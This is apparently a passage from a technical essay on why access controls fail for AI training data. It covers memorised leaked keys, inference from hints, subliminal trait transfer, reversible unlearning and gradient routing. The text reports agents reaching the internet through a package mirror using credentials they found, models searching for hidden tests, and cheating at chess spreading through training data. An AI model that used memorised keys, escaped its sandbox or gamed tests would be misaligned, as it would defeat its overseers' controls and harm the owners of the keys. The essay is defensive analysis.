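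The 119 GitHub keys in the study gave access to 9,720 code repositories, 4,270 of them private. One key belonged to a developer of software for radio transmitters, which manufacturers use in drones and toys. The developer first told the researchers that the key could only read public repositories, then checked and found that it had full access.

Exposed keys stayed online for 12 months on average, long enough for several web crawls to copy them. Demir and colleagues notified the owners and then checked the keys every day. Within two weeks, the number of exposed keys on the websites had halved, but the number that still worked had fallen by only 26 percent. After almost six months, 660 of the original 1,175 working keys still worked. If a training corpus already contains a key, deleting the key from the page doesn't help, because only the service that issued it can revoke it.

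Models reproduce such text. Al-Kaswan (2023), in *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code*, tested training samples that seemed likely to be extractable and recovered 47 percent of them from a 16-billion-parameter code model. Larger models memorised more. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs*, report that three deployed models returned service keys that also appear in public code on GitHub. For ethical reasons, they did not test whether the keys still worked. The models could not plausibly have produced these keys by chance, since a random key of 32 characters, each chosen from 64 symbols, has 2¹⁹² possible values.

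Job B's model can use a memorised key only if its requests can reach the service that accepts the key. The manifest limits the sandbox to the package mirror, but a mirror can become a route to the internet, as it did at OpenAI. Memorised credentials would have worked as well for the agents there as the credentials they found in a public dataset, and scanning the sandbox's files for secrets would not have revealed the memorised ones.

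### Inferring what the training data leaves out

The second premise has a long history of failure in databases. Database researchers call this the inference problem: a user combines permitted answers to work out a forbidden one, such as a colleague's salary from two averages. A database can record each user's queries and refuse the one that would complete the calculation. A training run has no equivalent point at which to refuse, because the model receives all the hints during the run and combines them in its weights.

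In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues tested whether language models make such inferences. In one of five tasks, they fine-tuned a model on distances between known cities and a city identified only by a code number. Without writing out any reasoning, the model could then state that the city was Paris and answer other questions about it.

Three distances are enough to identify an unnamed city. Paris is about 344 kilometres from London, 1,053 from Madrid and 878 from Berlin. The first distance places the city on a circle around London, the second leaves at most two points, and the third picks one of them. Three harmless sentences giving these distances therefore reveal the city to anyone who knows where the other three are, and a language model has already learned those locations before fine-tuning begins.

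Hints can be much weaker than this. Another of the tasks trained models on individual coin flips and asked whether the coin was biased. Suppose a coin lands heads 70 percent of the time. One head makes this bias only 1.4 times as likely relative to a fair coin, and one tail makes it 0.6 times as likely. After 100 flips with 70 heads, the ratio is

1.4⁷⁰ × 0.6³⁰ ≈ 3,700.

No single record is worth restricting, yet the hundred together settle the question.

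The results make it doubtful that a reviewer could find all the hints. *Connecting the Dots* reports that models sometimes learned the hidden fact through fine-tuning even when the same kind of model failed to infer it from examples in its prompt. Showing a model samples from a dataset could therefore miss what it would learn by training on the full dataset. GPT-4 also did better than GPT-3.5, so a dataset that is safe for one model may not be safe for its successor. The ability was unreliable, especially for smaller models and complicated patterns.

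Later work found that models can also infer in the other direction, from general facts to particular cases. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) trained GPT-4o on the names and habits of invented chatbots but not on any of their conversations. When the model then saw typical replies, it could name at least one of the chatbots responsible. The paper also cites evidence that models can describe a behaviour they were trained to show, even if the training data never described it.

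Flow labels don't solve this problem. If each distance has the empty label, the join of the labels is also empty, so Denning's rule treats the city's name as public. To protect the name, an organisation has to restrict enough of the distances, and how many depends on what the model already knows.

For job A, suppose the email provider excludes a company's merger announcement from the training data. The remaining messages may still include meetings between the two companies' lawyers and an order for new office signs. A spam filter trained on these messages has little opportunity to reveal the merger, because it only labels each message as spam or not spam, but a writing assistant trained on them could mention the merger in the text it generates.

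Training is meant to teach a model to make some inferences about withheld data. If job B's model infers from a bug report what the hidden tests probably check, and then writes code that handles those cases, it has solved the task in the intended way. A rule against learning anything about withheld data would forbid this. The team has to decide which facts the model must not learn by any route, and most withheld files may contain no such facts.

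### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The third premise can fail even when the data looks meaningless. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that lists of numbers can pass on a model's preferences, an effect they called subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues describe the usual design in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026). Researchers instruct a teacher model to love an animal, such as cats, and have it continue short sequences of random numbers. A program discards every answer that contains anything other than numbers in the requested format. A student model that starts from the same base model then trains on the remaining sequences without seeing the instruction. When asked afterwards for its favorite animal, the student often names the teacher's.

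A short calculation helps to explain why the shared base matters. Let w₀ be the weights that both models start from, and let w₀ + d be the teacher's weights after a small change that gives it the trait. (An instruction in the prompt leaves the weights alone, but it can have a similar effect on the outputs.) For some set of prompts, let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs change when its weights change slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. A training step of size η that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

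Δ = η JᵀJd.

The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

d · Δ = η |Jd|² ≥ 0.

The step therefore moves the student towards the teacher's change whenever the two models' outputs differ, and never away from it. This holds whatever the prompts are about. The calculation doesn't apply to a student with a different base, because the same position in the list of weights has a different function there. It also covers only one small step, and doesn't predict how strongly the student will show the trait.

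Researchers disagreed about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attributed it to low-rank adapters, a form of fine-tuning that lets each weight matrix change in only a few directions. In their experiments, the effect was strongest when the number of directions, called the rank, was intermediate, and it disappeared when all the weights could change freely. It also depended on the system prompt. One student model named wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9 percent without a system prompt.

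Feng and colleagues found that the first of these results came from using the same learning rate for every rank. When they tuned the rate separately for each rank, the trait transferred most strongly to students with the smallest adapters. After training on 25,800 sequences from a teacher that preferred cats, a student with a rank-1 adapter named cats 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a student whose weights could all change. With 500,000 sequences, full-weight training also produced a strong preference. A dataset that looks safe in a small trial can therefore pass on a trait when a team uses more of it or trains differently.

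Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Owls* that skills and misconduct can pass from teacher to student in the same way as harmless preferences for animals. The table shows the results for students with the same base model as their teachers.

| What the teacher had learned or was made to do | What the student trained on | Result for the student | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
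| Count letters in a list of words | Answers to unrelated instructions | 59.8% correct | 27.3% before training |
| Answer in French if the prompt contains a woman's name | Number sequences | French in 23.5% of such cases | 0% with men's names |
| Cheat in a chess game it cannot otherwise win | Number sequences | Hacked in 58.3% of games | 10.9% before training |

In the main French experiment and the chess experiment, the students trained on the teacher's next-token probabilities, which contain more information than the text alone. Dubiński and colleagues do not show how much the effect matters in commercial training, where datasets are larger and more varied.

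The effect mainly fails when the student and teacher are built on different base models. A student built on Nvidia's Nemotron got 9.5 percent of the letter counts right after training on the Qwen teacher's answers, against 9.3 percent for a control, although it could learn the task from ordinary examples. Two variants of the same family are too similar to prevent the effect. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that number sequences from the instruction-following version of OLMo 3 still carried a weak signal to its reasoning version, and vice versa.

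Tang, Anand and Paulo showed in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) that a preference can pass from teacher to student without a shared base model. They trained many students on number sequences and counted how many ended with a stronger preference than every control. When the teacher and student had the same base model, 97 percent did, with a median increase of 35.3 percentage points among them. When their architectures differed, 14 percent did, with a median increase of 2.5 points. Most of these experiments used very small models. Using different base models gave less protection when students learned from the teacher's probabilities, and the preference passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models.

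This matters for job B if the team reuses rollouts. Suppose one version of the model has learned to search for the hidden tests. The team discards every rollout in which it did so and trains a new model from the same base on the rest. Those rollouts look honest, but the chess experiment suggests that they could still pass on the tendency to cheat. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026), which studied synthetic data for agents, found that the traits a student acquires depend on both the model that generated the data and the prompts it received. It tested only supervised fine-tuning, so the risk in reinforcement learning is less certain.

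### What remains after access ends

Removing the trainer from a file's access control list stops the trainer from reading the file again. If job A's publisher ends its licence, the provider can do this for the news articles within seconds. But the spam filter keeps working as before, because its weights already reflect the articles.

Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. A typical method continues training until the model no longer answers questions about that data. Complete removal would be equivalent to revoking a permission. But a model can fail to answer a question even though its weights still contain the information, so a low score on those questions doesn't prove removal.

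Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, devised a stricter test. They applied unlearning to a set of facts, then fine-tuned the model on some of them and tested it on the others, which could not be inferred from the first group. The model regained 88 percent of its pre-unlearning accuracy. Fine-tuning on the first group would not have helped with the second if unlearning had removed the facts.

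Che, Casper and colleagues likewise reported in 2025, in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, that 16 steps of fine-tuning were enough to undo leading unlearning methods. How serious this is depends on who can change the weights. Outsiders can't fine-tune the filter if the email provider runs it on its own servers, so suppressing the articles' influence may satisfy the publisher. But if the provider has released the weights, anyone can try to restore that influence.

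Revocation also has to cover models that learned from the first one. If the provider used the old filter to label examples for a new one, deleting the old filter leaves some of its influence in the new one. The team needs to know which datasets each model generated or labelled, and which later models were trained on them.

### Expiring keys and keys tied to a machine

Short-lived keys largely restore the first premise for services that the team controls. In job B's manifest, a grader's grant lasts 20 minutes, whereas exposed keys typically stay online for 12 months. Even if the grader's key ended up in a log, and the log in a training corpus, the key would have expired long before any model could learn it.

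Tying a key to a machine also protects it during those 20 minutes. The service requires both the key and a signature, and producing the signature requires a second secret that never leaves the machine's hardware. A copied or memorised key is useless on any other machine. It could still work if the model's code ran on the same machine and could request signatures, so the sandbox must not have access to the signing hardware.

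Issuing a new key for every grant mainly adds administrative work. A program has to issue the keys, and a job that restarts on another machine needs new ones. Services that accept only long-lived keys need a broker in front of them. Job B's model may also have memorised keys that other organisations exposed, which this method does not affect, so the team still needs a proxy that removes any credential the job did not receive through a grant.

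### Labels based on origin

The third premise fails when someone judges data by its content. Denning's rule would have labelled the number sequences correctly, because a program computed them from the teacher's weights. The error is to remove the label because the numbers look harmless. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that even filters given a full description of the hidden preference did not reliably stop it from passing to other models through ordinary-looking answers. The paper recommends combining records of the data's origin with audits of the dataset and the trained model.

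An origin label has to cover the models that selected the data as well as those that wrote it. Feng and colleagues also studied a method in which a model only scores existing pairs of answers, and the student trains on the highest-scoring pairs. The student still acquired the preference that the scoring model had been told to have. In Denning's terms, this is an implicit flow, as with the passages missing from job A's cleaned file. Even a dataset written entirely by people therefore needs the label of any model that helped choose its contents.

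This repair causes label creep. Developers use models to write training examples, filter web pages and grade answers. If one of those models has the label {M, N}, everything it writes or selects gets that label, and so does every model trained on the results. A company that applied the rule strictly might soon have little unrestricted data left.

The experiments support at most a narrow exception. Traits usually pass weakly or not at all when a student with a different base trains only on a teacher's number sequences, not its probabilities, so a team could relax the label on such data. This would be a declassification based on measured risk, without the guarantee of Denning's rule. Ordinary text should keep its label even if the bases differ. In the experiments by Draganov and colleagues, the preference passed in nearly all combinations of teacher and student, including those from different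 model families. For example, a Qwen3 model trained on filtered answers from a Gemma 3 model showed the teacher's preference for Ronald Reagan in 96 percent of its test answers.

### Restricted knowledge in a removable part

Another approach prepares for revocation during training. Gradient routing, introduced by Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues in 2024, reserves part of a network for a chosen kind of data. Call the reserved weights v and the others u. An example with the restricted label updates only the reserved part:

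u stays the same, and v becomes v − η gᵥ,

where gᵥ is the part of the gradient that concerns v. Other examples update u as usual. To revoke the data, the developer sets v to zero. Unlike the expert modules in FlexOlmo, both parts learn in a single training run, so the developer needs all the data in one place.

Gradient routing can also help with unlabelled examples. Once v contains knowledge of a subject, an unlabelled text on that subject tends to produce smaller updates in u, because the network already predicts the text well using v. This could limit what u learns from some of the scattered hints that defeat the second premise.

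Shilov, Cloud and colleagues improved the method in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) and tested it by removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. When some of the labels were wrong, their version removed biology with less damage to other knowledge than leaving the labelled articles out of training did. Restoring the biology knowledge took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as it did after a standard unlearning method.

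Some influence of the restricted data can remain in u after v is removed. If the network uses v when it processes an ordinary example, v affects the error on that example and therefore the update to u. The method therefore doesn't provide noninterference by itself.

The main drawback is that the team has to decide before training what it may later need to remove. Job A could reserve a part of the filter for licensed news and delete it when the contract ends, but it couldn't reserve a part for each of several million customers. Each reserved part also leaves less capacity for the rest of the network. The experiments so far have used models much smaller than the leading ones.

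### Training again without the data

Retraining from a point before the model first read the data is the most dependable repair for the fourth premise, but the compute it takes varies enormously. The provider in the earlier example retrains its spam filter every week anyway, so a withdrawn article would disappear from the newest version within days. Repeating Reflection's pretraining run would take about 3.2 million GPU-hours, and few companies would do that to remove one publisher's withdrawn articles.

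The usual compromise is to collect withdrawals and retrain on a schedule. Wutschitz and colleagues warn that such delays can leak information to people whose access has ended. If a company retrains every 13 weeks, a withdrawal waits six and a half weeks on average before the next run even begins. During that time, the model continues to use the data even though the permission system shows that access has ended.

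In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) apply an unlearning method to a model, damage the weights with random noise, and train the result to imitate the unlearned model's outputs. In their tests, this could make the removed knowledge about as hard to recover as it is from a model retrained on filtered data, using 60 to 80 percent of the computation that retraining takes. However, the unlearned model, which acts as the teacher, once learned the restricted data. The experiments on subliminal learning give a reason to test the new model for other traits of the teacher, particularly if much of the original weights survives the noise.

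Retraining doesn't make the second premise true, because the new model can learn the same fact from hints in the remaining data. The team can ask the finished model about the facts that most need protection, and fine-tune a copy to see whether those facts emerge. If they do, the team can restrict who may use the model. Someone has to write down the protected facts for these tests, so the testers need access to information that the training job was not allowed to have.
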